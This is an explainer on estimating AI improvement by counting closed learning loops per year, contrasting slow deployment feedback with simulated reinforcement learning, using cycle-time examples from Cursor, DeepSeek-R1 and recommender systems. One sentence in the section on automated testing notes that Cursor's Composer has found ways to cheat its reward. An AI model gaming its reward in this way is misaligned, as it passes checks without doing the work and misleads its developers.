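# Estimating how fast AI could improve by learning from deployment, compared with simulated reinforcement learning

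## What an iteration-count estimate is and what it is used to argue

An iteration-count estimate is a forecast of how fast an AI system will improve at some kind of work, based on how many rounds of learning it can complete. In each round, the system acts, someone finds out how the action went, and the system changes in response. The forecaster estimates how long a round takes, divides a year by that length to get the number of rounds, and compounds the improvement from each round to get a rate of progress. Forecasters use the method mainly to compare practice on constructed tasks, where results come back in seconds or hours, with learning from real work, where the system may wait a year to find out whether it did well.

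### Learning by trial and error

Both ways of learning can use reinforcement learning (RL), which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. Learning usually changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, equates learning with updating those numbers.

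In each round of training, the model attempts a task, and a test, a formula or a person gives the result a numerical score. The attempt is called a rollout, and the score is called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the choices behind high-scoring attempts become more likely and those behind low-scoring attempts less likely. The next round starts from the updated model, which can reach solutions, and mistakes, that the old model would almost never have produced. The number of rounds therefore matters as well as the amount of data.

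In simulated RL, the developer can run, grade and reset a task at will. Repairing computer code is one example. The model receives a copy of a program with a known bug and a set of automated tests. It edits the program, the tests run, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. Then the computer restores the broken program and the model tries again, perhaps alongside hundreds of copies of itself working on the same bug. Formal mathematics suits the method equally well. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

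Suppose a company gives the same model its sales campaign for the year and cares about the year's revenue. The model picks the customers to approach, writes to them and adjusts its offers. The company knows the revenue in January. The developer must then collect the records, train a new version, test it and release it before a better model can run the next campaign, which takes another year to produce a result. This is deployment learning, in which a developer updates a model on what happened when people used it for real work. Silver and Sutton list sales and profit among the signals that could serve as rewards, so the mathematics of RL allows this kind of learning, but each iteration here takes more than a year.

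Most deployed models do not learn from moment to moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, after which users work with fixed weights for months while the developer gathers feedback for the next version. The alternative is continual learning, in which the weights change during use. The Initiative's example is a coding assistant that updates whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Such a system would remove much of the wait between versions, but not the wait for outcomes. Even a model that updates every minute could not learn from December's revenue until that figure was available.

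### The slow-feedback argument

The case for slow progress is short enough to set out in premises:

1. A model becomes good at a kind of work through rounds of feedback on that work.
2. For much valuable work, the outcome that matters arrives months or years after the action.
3. A round cannot close before its outcome arrives, so few rounds fit into a year.
4. Therefore improvement through deployment learning compounds slowly.

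The step from 3 to 4 depends on the unstated premise that each round brings only a modest improvement. If each of a thousand rounds improved performance by 0.05%, the compounded gain would be about 65%, far less than the gain from a single round that tripled performance. The estimate therefore also requires the size of the improvement per round, which is probably harder to estimate than the number of rounds.

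There is a second gap between claims about deployment learning and claims about AI progress in general, because few rounds of real feedback would hardly matter if a model could learn the same skills elsewhere. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it cannot. He says AI companies lack the data with which a model could practise most jobs, and that learning more from each example cannot help where no examples exist. He thinks simulation fails too, because automated researchers cannot grade success at work they do not yet understand, and a market's preferences only come into existence when people buy and sell. He concludes that the only remaining way to learn is to interact with the real world "in serial time", one thing after another.

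Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, put more weight on the harm mistakes can cause. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how far developers could scale up each round over the one before. This limit has little to do with delayed feedback, since a car that brakes too late produces its feedback at once, so the estimate needs different entries for the two causes.

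Silver and Sutton, who expect learning from experience to take AI beyond human ability, accept part of the argument. They point out that a new drug needs real-world trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

### What could speed up the count

Three replies could each overturn the conclusion, and anyone who makes an estimate has to put a value on all of them.

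Many copies of a model can learn at once. A human sales manager runs one campaign a year, but a developer could place copies of one model with ten thousand firms and train the next version on all ten thousand results. Each round would still take a year but would yield far more data. Tom Davidson makes a related point in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026): if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. But those are years of human work. The recordings don't show the results of anything the model did, so they contain no complete round of its own trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that pooling experience across firms would go smoothly. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the learning may have to happen separately in each sector or even each firm,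 and privacy rules restrict what firms can share. It is still unclear how far one very large round can replace ten smaller ones in a row.

Early signals can also stand in for late outcomes. Sales teams, for example, judge their work within weeks by looking at replies, meetings and signed trials. RL does this formally with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from the present situation. The training algorithm can respond to changes in this estimate without waiting for the final outcome. Silver and Sutton credit this family of methods with superhuman backgammon and expect it to return for learning from long tasks before they are finished. Reed worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. He gives the example of SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, where the software's maintainers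 would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept. This complicates the argument for both sides, because code repair is the leading example of fast, reliable feedback. If passing tests is only a stand-in for good code, some rounds of simulated RL are less useful than they seem.

The remaining reply is that skills learned in simulation carry over to real work. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed this with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She imagined that ten million repetitions on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to learn a profession from ten million to ten thousand. She offered these figures as an illustration, without measurements to support them. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against his view, so this is one of the few tests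 that both camps have named.

Davidson defends a different kind of transfer. He notes that a network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning algorithm mastered both games. He argues that AI researchers, human or artificial, could therefore develop a better way of learning on digital tasks and apply it to jobs that no simulation covers. If he is right, each round teaches more, while the number of rounds in a year stays the same. Reed replies that nobody can tell which learning algorithm is better without testing them on a varied set of real problems. The AI companies' own conduct gives the doubters some support. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that AI labs were paying to build particular office skills into their models, which looks odd if they expected models to pick those skills up on the job. But he also conceded that training a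 common skill once may cost less than having every copy learn it again for each customer.

### Why forecasters of takeoff care

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people disagree about how long it would take. Fast takeoff scenarios usually involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research, the resulting systems do it better, and progress accelerates without much new hardware. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that one camp thinks the world could start to change within months of that point, while the other expects it to take more like five years, twenty, or longer.

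Slow feedback would not limit every stage of AI progress equally. AI research happens inside the AI companies, and Davidson points out that they can watch their models do that work, find out what goes wrong and build training tasks to fix it. He divides the future into three phases: ordinary scaling until AI matches human AI researchers, then the software intelligence explosion, then the spread of AI into thousands of specific jobs. A count of yearly sales campaigns is mostly relevant to the third phase. Even if the count is entirely correct, an explosion in AI research could still happen earlier. To rule that out, a forecaster needs evidence that AI research itself depends on slow feedback.

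The answer also affects how much warning people get. Cotra said she would prefer a world in which AI needs vast amounts of real data to learn each job, because harms would then appear in small forms first and people could practise dealing with them. She fears a system that acquires its abilities almost entirely from simulation and use inside the company, and is then released to an unprepared public.

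### Learning speed and adoption speed

Arguments about AI timelines often confuse how fast a model can learn with how fast firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the decision to use those products, and the slow spread of that use through society. They say their case for gradual economic impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their best historical example is electrification, where productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear because owners had to redesign their factories. Because that was a delay in adoption, it is the wrong figure to use for the length of a learning round.

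Still, the two speeds affect each other. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as claiming that each advance must wait until the previous one is in wide use. Each learning round would then include the time adoption takes. That claim seems too strong as a general rule, since a developer can begin to learn from its first few customers. But slow adoption surely reduces the data that each round brings in. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Contracts can reduce the data further. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

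### The quantities to fill in

An estimate needs six entries. The figures below are invented, to show what sort of answer each entry calls for.

| Quantity | Meaning | Code repair in simulation | Yearly sales campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Length of one closed loop: the feedback delay plus collection, training, testing and release | 1 hour | 15 months |
| Number of loops | Closed loops that fit into a year, end to end | 8,760 | 0.8 |
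| Data per loop | Attempts and outcomes behind one round of learning | Thousands of graded attempts | One revenue figure per client firm |
| Proxy quality | How well an early signal predicts the outcome that matters | Do fixes that pass the tests satisfy the maintainers? | Do meetings in March predict revenue in December? |
| Transfer | Share of an improvement that carries over to another setting | From practice bugs to a firm's own software | From simulated customers to real ones |
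| Gain per loop | Improvement in real performance from one closed loop | Probably tiny | Possibly large |

Counting each model update as a loop can easily inflate the number of loops. Suppose the sales model's developer starts a new batch of year-long campaigns every month. After the first year, results arrive monthly, so the developer can release twelve updates a year. But each result reflects choices made by a model that began work at least a year earlier. The developer still completes only 0.8 closed loops a year, because it takes at least fifteen months to apply a lesson, test it against revenue and correct it.

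The amount of data per loop can be misleading, because many attempts may carry little information. Toby Ord examines this problem for reasoning models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. When an attempt runs past 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), training gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A year-long campaign judged only on whether it hits its revenue target also yields at most one bit. A developer who records which customers replied, and to what, can get far more information from the same year, but only by trusting those early signals.

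## Measuring the cycle time of learning from deployment

Cycle time is probably the easiest entry in the estimate to measure, because it takes only a clock and a record of which version of the model did what. The clock for one closed loop runs from the release of one version to the release of a version that has learned from its results, through six stages:

1. The model acts. It edits some code, say, or writes to a customer.
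2. The outcome arrives. The programmer keeps the edit or deletes it; the customer buys or doesn't.
3. The developer collects the records and turns each outcome into a reward.
4. A training run changes the weights.
5. Regression tests check that the new version has not become worse at something the old one did well.
6. The developer releases the new version to users.

The number of loops then follows from a single division:

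closed loops per year = 8,760 ÷ cycle time in hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so a one-week cycle of 168 hours gives 52 loops. Adding up the six stages separately can overstate the cycle time, since a developer can process the first outcomes while later ones are still coming in. Timing the whole loop from end to end is safer. The number of loops per year is still an upper limit, because it assumes that each loop starts the moment the last one finishes and that every new version passes its tests.

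### Updates and closed loops

The sales model described earlier could receive twelve updates a year while completing less than one closed loop. With daily releases, the gap between the number of updates and the number of closed loops becomes much wider.

Suppose a company sells subscriptions and counts a sale as a success if the customer is still paying 90 days later. A model writes the offers. Each night the developer trains it on the outcomes that came in that day, and releases the updated model the next morning. An offer written on day 0 therefore first affects the model released on day 91. Every release from then through day 181 learns from offers the original model wrote. The release on day 182 is the first to learn from offers written by an updated model. Once the system is running, the company releases 365 updates a year but completes only about four learning cycles, because each cycle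 takes 91 days. If the first update taught the model to offer discounts that attract people who soon cancel, the developer will release 90 more updates before the mistake shows up in the outcome data.

A forecaster who counts these updates as loops overestimates the number of loops by a factor of 91, and compounding makes the error in predicted improvement far larger. If each loop improved performance by a hypothetical 1%, four loops a year would improve it by about 4%, while 365 would multiply it by almost 38.

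A developer can prevent the confusion by keeping a log that labels every action with the version that took it. Each new version gets a generation number one higher than that of the version whose behaviour supplied most of its new training data. In the subscription example, all the releases from day 91 to day 181 belong to generation 1. Over a year, the number of releases is the number of updates, and the increase in the generation number is the number of closed loops.

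Online advertising has the same problem. Advertisers often pay only when a click leads to a purchase, so platforms train models to predict which clicks will. According to *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025), clicks typically come within minutes of an ad appearing, but purchases can follow hours to weeks after the click. Platforms update their models constantly, but this doesn't shorten the wait for purchases. For example, *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that serves over 400 million users and sends new weights to its servers in real time.

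Failures take the longest to confirm. A purchase counts as soon as it happens, but the method in *MTL-MHOL* (2026) records "no sale" only after the full waiting period, because recording it earlier would count slow buyers as people who never buy. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) explains that many platforms usually train on fresh but incomplete results instead, then correct for the bias. In *TWICE* (2026), the main model trains on each click after a short wait, and any later purchase updates only a separate model of how long buyers take.

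These early updates are useful. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) compared methods for predicting purchases that customers do not later return, and every continuously updated model beat the models without continuous training. The estimate should therefore still include the update count, which measures how quickly a model can follow changing tastes and prices. But the count doesn't measure how often there is new evidence about whether changes to the model worked. Old data also cause less trouble in advertising than they do for a model that learns to act by trial and error. Advertising models mostly predict what people will do, and last month's purchase remains a valid example whichever version of the model chose the ad.

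### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed timings for such a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The editor records what users do with the model's work. In each cycle, the team gathers billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, the company's own collection of coding tasks, and releases it if the tests show no serious regression. The whole process takes about five hours.

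A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour cycle could repeat 1,752 times. This is an upper limit, because Cursor says it can release a version "as often as" every five hours, and users learn nothing new about the model from a checkpoint that fails its tests. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the other stages must take up most of the cycle, but Jackson and colleagues give only the total time.

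The 1,752 loops also apply to only one outcome, the user's reaction. If the outcome of interest is whether the code is still easy to maintain six months later, the same system completes at most two loops a year, however many checkpoints it releases.

Speed has a second purpose here. A five-hour cycle lets Cursor keep its data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the version in training is also the version that produced the data. The company had explained why this matters in September 2025, when it described the training of Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

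0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show only suggestions with a better than 25% chance. The training algorithm, a policy gradient method, works out how to shift the weights by averaging over choices sampled from the current model. After the shift, the old records describe the choices of a model that is no longer in use.

Suppose, for example, that Tab keeps showing a kind of suggestion that users accept 10% of the time. Each one earns an average reward of −0.15, so training makes the model show fewer of them. If the developer keeps training on the same records, training will continue to penalise a habit that the new model has already dropped, and may start to suppress suggestions that users would have liked. Jackson and colleagues cite the danger of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps as a reason to keep Composer's data fresh.

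Tab's loop is even shorter. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 4,380 to 5,840 loops a year, or fewer if training and testing take extra time. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive in that interval.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) offers independent support for shorter intervals. It examines training on choices between pairs of answers, and reports that periodic updates help more as the period shrinks. In the periodic method it describes, the developer trains new models from the same starting point each time, so shorter periods also require more training. The paper's own method instead makes small updates as the choices come in.

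Cursor also wants large batches because the reward from real use is noisy. Users and their tasks differ, and each real request gets only one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the AI infrastructure company Fireworks contrasts this with simulation, where the model might try the same task 16 or 128 times and the developer can compare the attempts. With one attempt per request, the developer has to average out the noise over many users. If half of all users are pleased with the model, the share measured in a sample of 100 sessions will typically be off by about five percentage points, compared with about half a point in a sample of 10,000.

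Cycle time therefore depends on how many people use the product. Suppose that collecting data takes two hours of Cursor's five-hour cycle (an invented figure). A company with a thousandth of the traffic would need 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to collect the same amount. It would complete about four cycles a year, even if its users responded as quickly as Cursor's.

On-policy training also has drawbacks. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in the same interview that Cursor has to take very large training steps and that its GPUs sit idle for long periods. He adds that nobody will use a bad model long enough to provide feedback. Cursor therefore has to make Composer good in simulation before the first real loop can begin.

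### Longer tasks and slower loops

Cursor expects this cycle to lengthen. Jackson and colleagues predict that coding agents will increasingly work in the background, with users checking on them every few hours or less often. Each reaction should then be more informative, because the user is judging finished work. Cassano said his team was shortening the interval between releases while it looked for stable training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as the model took on longer tasks.

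If feedback takes one hour of the present cycle and everything else takes four, the ceiling is 1,752 loops a year. When users judge a task after eight hours instead, the cycle grows to 12 hours and the ceiling falls to 730. When they judge a project after three days, the cycle is 76 hours and the ceiling is 115.

When Cursor trained Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI, it weighted the reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. The range of work is also widening. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes the company's first model built for more than software engineering, with uses that include finance and legal work. A lawyer may react to a draft contract within the hour, but a badly worded clause might not cause trouble for years.

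Feedback on a finished task may also be no easier to learn from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* warns that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one reward at the end is a poor guide to which decision went wrong. Cursor partly addressed this by inserting a short hint at the point of a mistake and training the model towards what it would have done with the hint. Without such help, longer tasks could mean fewer loops a year and less learning from each attempt.

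### Daily updates and week-long tests

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see, also update frequently. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes one that gets full training every day and smaller updates in between. But engineers need much longer to find out whether a change to such a system's design helped.

*Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a new component for a recommender that is updated daily. The engineers let the component warm up for seven days, then ran a seven-day A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. At that pace, a team that works on one change at a time can complete 26 rounds of design and testing a year, while the model receives 365 updates. In *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation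 for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), Kuaishou's engineers give each variant 5% of the traffic for seven days, which allows 52 rounds a year. An estimate should keep these rounds separate from the model's own learning about users, since they teach the engineers about the design.

More traffic would do little to shorten Kuaishou's test. The engineers compare daily totals, so they get seven readings per variant in a week. Extra users would make each reading less noisy but wouldn't increase the number of readings.

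Meta has automated a similar process. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts the settings of live recommenders, such as how many candidate videos each source may contribute. Every three days, the agent reviews the results and chooses new settings, which allows about 122 rounds a year. It learns by keeping a record of its past decisions and their effects. No weights change, so this is not deployment learning in the strict sense, but it is a closed loop on a live product with a published cycle time.

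There is less evidence for general-purpose assistants. In AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Ronak Malde, founder of the start-up Trajectory, calls current research "pseudo-continual" learning, because developers still train in offline batches and the records may no longer be on-policy by the time they are used. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's news page, claims that xAI's chatbot improves every week from real use. If that is right, the chatbot gets 52 updates a year, but the number of closed loops is still unknown because the page doesn't give the age of the data behind each update.

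### Feedback delays in different kinds of work

The table below estimates learning cycles per year by dividing a year by the feedback delay alone. This ignores the time needed for collection, training, testing and release, so the actual number of cycles will be lower. Where a source gives a range, the table states the value used.

| Work | Outcome | Feedback delay | Most loops per year | Basis for the delay |
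|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an ad | A click | Minutes (10 used here) | 52,560 | *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* |
| Editing code for a user who is present | The user's reaction | Within 1 hour (1 hour used here) | 8,760 | Jackson and colleagues |
| Coding in the background | The user's verdict on the task | A few hours (4 used here) | 2,190 | Jackson and colleagues, as a forecast |
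| Adjusting a recommender | Change in use or running costs | 3 days | 122 | Azhar and colleagues |
| Selling through an ad | A purchase | Hours to weeks (4 weeks used here) | 13 | *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* |
| Running a sales team | Revenue for the quarter | 91 days | 4 | The calendar |
| Testing a drug | Patients' health at the end of the trial | 2 years | 0.5 | Assumption for illustration |

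The last two rows have weaker support than the others. Companies add up their revenue every quarter, but a sale to a large customer may take longer than a quarter from first contact to signature. Clinical trials vary even more in length. A trial that measures blood pressure after twelve weeks could in principle allow four loops a year, whereas one that follows patients until they relapse may run for many years.

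Advertising appears twice, once with clicks as the outcome and once with purchases at four weeks. Clicks allow about 4,000 times as many loops. The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of industry, so an estimate of "learning from sales" or "learning from coding" means little unless the forecaster says which result counts as success.

### Which stages AI can shorten

If AI reduced every stage except the wait for the outcome to nothing, the number of loops would rise by a factor of

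cycle time ÷ feedback delay

Perfect automation would speed up Composer's cycle by a factor of about five, since feedback takes up to an hour of the five-hour cycle. The yearly sales campaign had a 15-month cycle that included a 12-month wait, so automation would speed it up by a factor of only 1.25, from 0.8 loops a year to one. The subscription company already trains and releases overnight, so it would gain almost nothing.

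Release is already quick where developers have worked to speed it up. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, so sending the whole model to distant servers after each training step would be slow. Cursor instead sends only the differences from the previous version, which compress to a few gigabytes (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Dzhulgakov says the transfer usually takes less than a minute, and that the servers pause for about 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same technique when it trains on real use.

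AI can also take over much of the testing. tianpan.co's *Why Your AI Model Is Always 6 Months Behind* (2026), an engineering blog post, recommends giving a candidate model copies of real requests, hiding its answers from users and having a second model grade them. The post says developers then know within hours, instead of weeks, whether a change has helped. But nobody acts on a hidden answer, so it can't lead to a purchase, a complaint or a bug, and the developer learns only the grade the second model gives it. Rushing the tests could also do harm, given that Composer has found ways to cheat its reward.

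Human decisions can also cause delay. *Position* (2026) argues that developers lose performance when a deployed system receives rewards but has to wait for a person to decide when and how to update it. In CORAL, an agent does work that previously fell to engineers. It analyses the data, recalls the last three cycles and proposes new settings, while a separate program keeps each proposal within budget. Automation doesn't remove the three-day wait, because a change needs time to show up in users' behaviour. Azhar and colleagues call three days a sensible default that they have not tuned, so a shorter cycle might work.

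The wait can shrink when part of it is the AI's own working time. In the eight-hour coding task, the user can't judge the result until the agent finishes. If a faster model did the same job in two hours and the user checked it immediately, the cycle would fall from 12 hours to six, and the maximum would double to 1,460 loops a year. Most of that gain would disappear if the user didn't check until the next morning.

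## Measuring the cycle time of simulated reinforcement learning

Most of the delay in simulated RL is the AI's own working time, because nobody has to wait for a customer to decide or a programmer to read the code.

### Inside a training step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a training system into a generator that produces the rollouts, an environment that grades them, and a trainer that updates the weights. The environment is often a sandbox, an isolated computer where code the model writes can run safely.

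Most open models learn through some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at each task and compares them:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

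When the trainer waits for a complete batch, the slowest rollout sets the length of the step. Garg and Li (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, had a model attempt 40 arithmetic problems 32 times each. About 99% of the attempts finished within 40 seconds, but the last 1% took another 80 seconds. Rollout times also vary widely for coding agents. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest rollout took over four times as long as the median, and in *Libra* (2026) the longest tenth of rollouts took up more than half of the rollout time.

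Tools and grading add to the delay. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, they exceeded their account's limits and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Tests and answer-checkers grade quickly, but using a second language model as a judge is slower. In *Kevin* (2025), a model learns to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). Each GPU stops generating text while it runs and grades the kernels it has just generated. Runs of 40 to 50 steps took multiple days on limited hardware. Even if 50 steps took only two days, each step would have taken almost an hour.

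Updating the weights often takes less of the cycle time than generating rollouts. *PEARL* (2026) measured a software task in which rollouts took 81.8% of the total time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

### Steps per year

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the historical baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, coding and logic questions whose answers a program could check. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and updated the model 10,400 times, using 512 attempted answers for each update. That is one update every 69 seconds, or about 460,000 a year.

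But R1-Zero's training system generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model went through 16 updates before it made new attempts. R1-Zero therefore completed only 650 closed loops, each taking 18 minutes. Over those loops, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The table compares R1-Zero with two more recent systems. The annual figures assume that training continues at the same pace all year.

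| System | Task | Rollouts per round | Time per round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Maths, coding and logic | 8,192 | 18 minutes | 28,800 |
| CaPtain | Controlling a simulated robot | About 285 | 21 minutes | 25,300 |
| Frontis-MA1, waiting for every rollout | Machine-learning engineering | 256 | 97 minutes | 5,400 |

Actual runs are much shorter. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of an open model for 750 steps and later extending the run to 2,300. The run ended because computing power ran out, while the model was still improving.

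In *CaPtain* (2026), a model writes programs that control a robot. The simulator completes 824 attempts an hour by running 64 to 80 side by side, so each attempt takes about five minutes. If a real robot also needed five minutes per attempt, including the time to put the objects back, it would take 69 hours to match one hour of simulation. Nearly all of that advantage would come from the number of copies, which increases the data per loop but does not shorten the loop.

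### Training without waiting

Asynchronous training removes the wait for the slowest rollout. The generator runs continuously and adds finished rollouts to a queue, and the trainer takes a batch from the queue whenever it is ready. In PipelineRL, a popular version, the generator switches to the new weights in the middle of a rollout, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the model.

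The AI company Reflection used this method to train Beam, an open model for coding and other long tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. If the trainer had waited for these long rollouts to finish, the average step would have taken at least 1.2 hours, or at most 7,300 steps a year. Reflection instead kept 110,000 rollouts in progress and sent out new weights in 12 seconds.

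The drawback is that the training data are stale. On average, Beam learned from tokens generated by a model five versions older than the one in training. Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by an importance ratio, which is the probability that the current model would choose the token divided by the probability under the model that chose it. If the old model chose a word with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.1, the word counts half as much. The ratios vary more as the data age, and a few very large ones can destabilise training.

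Developers therefore limit the age of the data or the size of the ratio. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that ignores tokens past an age limit but keeps the rest of a long rollout, while *GLM-5* (2026) clips the ratios at both ends. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) found in tests before its main run that asynchronous training did not hurt performance. However, when an AI agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduced an earlier result about stale data, training collapsed beyond a certain staleness at both model sizes it tried, unless a correction was applied.

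Asynchronous training also complicates the count, because each update uses data from before the last few updates. A rough conversion is:

closed loops per year ≈ updates per year ÷ (average age of the data in versions + 1)

By this measure, Beam needed about six updates for each closed loop. In one of Chen and colleagues' coding runs, the generator delivered 1.95 rollouts a second, and each update used a batch of 512. At that rate, the system would make an update every 4.4 minutes, or 120,000 a year. It accepted data up to 16 versions old. If all its data had been that old, it would have completed only about 7,100 loops a year.

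*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that asynchronous training cut the average step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8 for a model that learns to build machine-learning programs. If the data were typically one step old, a closed loop would take two steps, or 101.6 minutes, which is slightly longer than the original 97.0. Training would use almost twice as much data per hour, but it would not complete more loops. Asynchronous training helps more on tasks where a few rollouts take far longer than the rest, because a 12-minute rollout no longer has to wait six hours for another to finish.

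### How longer tasks slow simulation

A simulator can remove the months of waiting between a sales email and a signed contract, but each loop still takes at least as long as the model spends on the work. Six-hour rollouts allow at most 1,460 loops a year, fewer than the 1,752 possible with Cursor's five-hour cycle with real users. If the model worked for a week before anyone graded the result, the maximum would fall to 52.

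Steps can take longer even when the tasks stay the same. In Libra's experiments, the average rollout grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500 during training, until generating rollouts took longer than learning from them. In another of Chen and colleagues' runs, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51. The trainer spent 74% of its time waiting, partly because the system discarded rollouts for the 55% of problems that the model already solved on every attempt.

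Longer rollouts also spread the same reward over more tokens. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares RL with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, but the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that the model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

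For a pass-or-fail task that the model completes with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The average information in a pass/fail result peaks at one bit when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%.

Ord estimates the length of a rollout from a test by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output. If so, training on such tasks would provide at most one bit of information per million output tokens, roughly a millionth of the rate in pre-training.

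The result assumes that the model learns only from the final pass or fail and that processing a token takes about the same compute in both kinds of training. It also relies on a guess at the output count. Partial credit would raise the limit on what the model can learn, though Ord doubts it would add more than a few useful bits. He also points out that some bits are worth more than others. For example, whether a plan worked matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

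R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so its correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. That was enough to take the model from poor to strong at competition mathematics, so the number of bits is a weak guide to the gain per loop. Ord's explanation is that RL produces deep skill in a narrow area, and that the low information limits breadth.

### The longer-horizon puzzle

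If longer tasks mean fewer loops and less information per token, AI progress should have slowed. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel invited short essays in 2026 on questions including why it hadn't. He gave two reasons to expect a slowdown. A model may have to work for days before anyone can grade it, so each unit of computing power yields less reward. Developers had also already increased the computing power for RL by several factors of ten, an increase they could not immediately repeat.

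Developers did find more computing power, at least outside the leading labs. R1-Zero used about 101,000 GPU-hours, while Beam's four-week campaign used up to 7 million, on newer chips. Beam's production runs alone generated more than 80 million rollouts, 15 times as many as R1-Zero's. But Reflection may have been catching up with the leading labs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much computing power those labs could still add.

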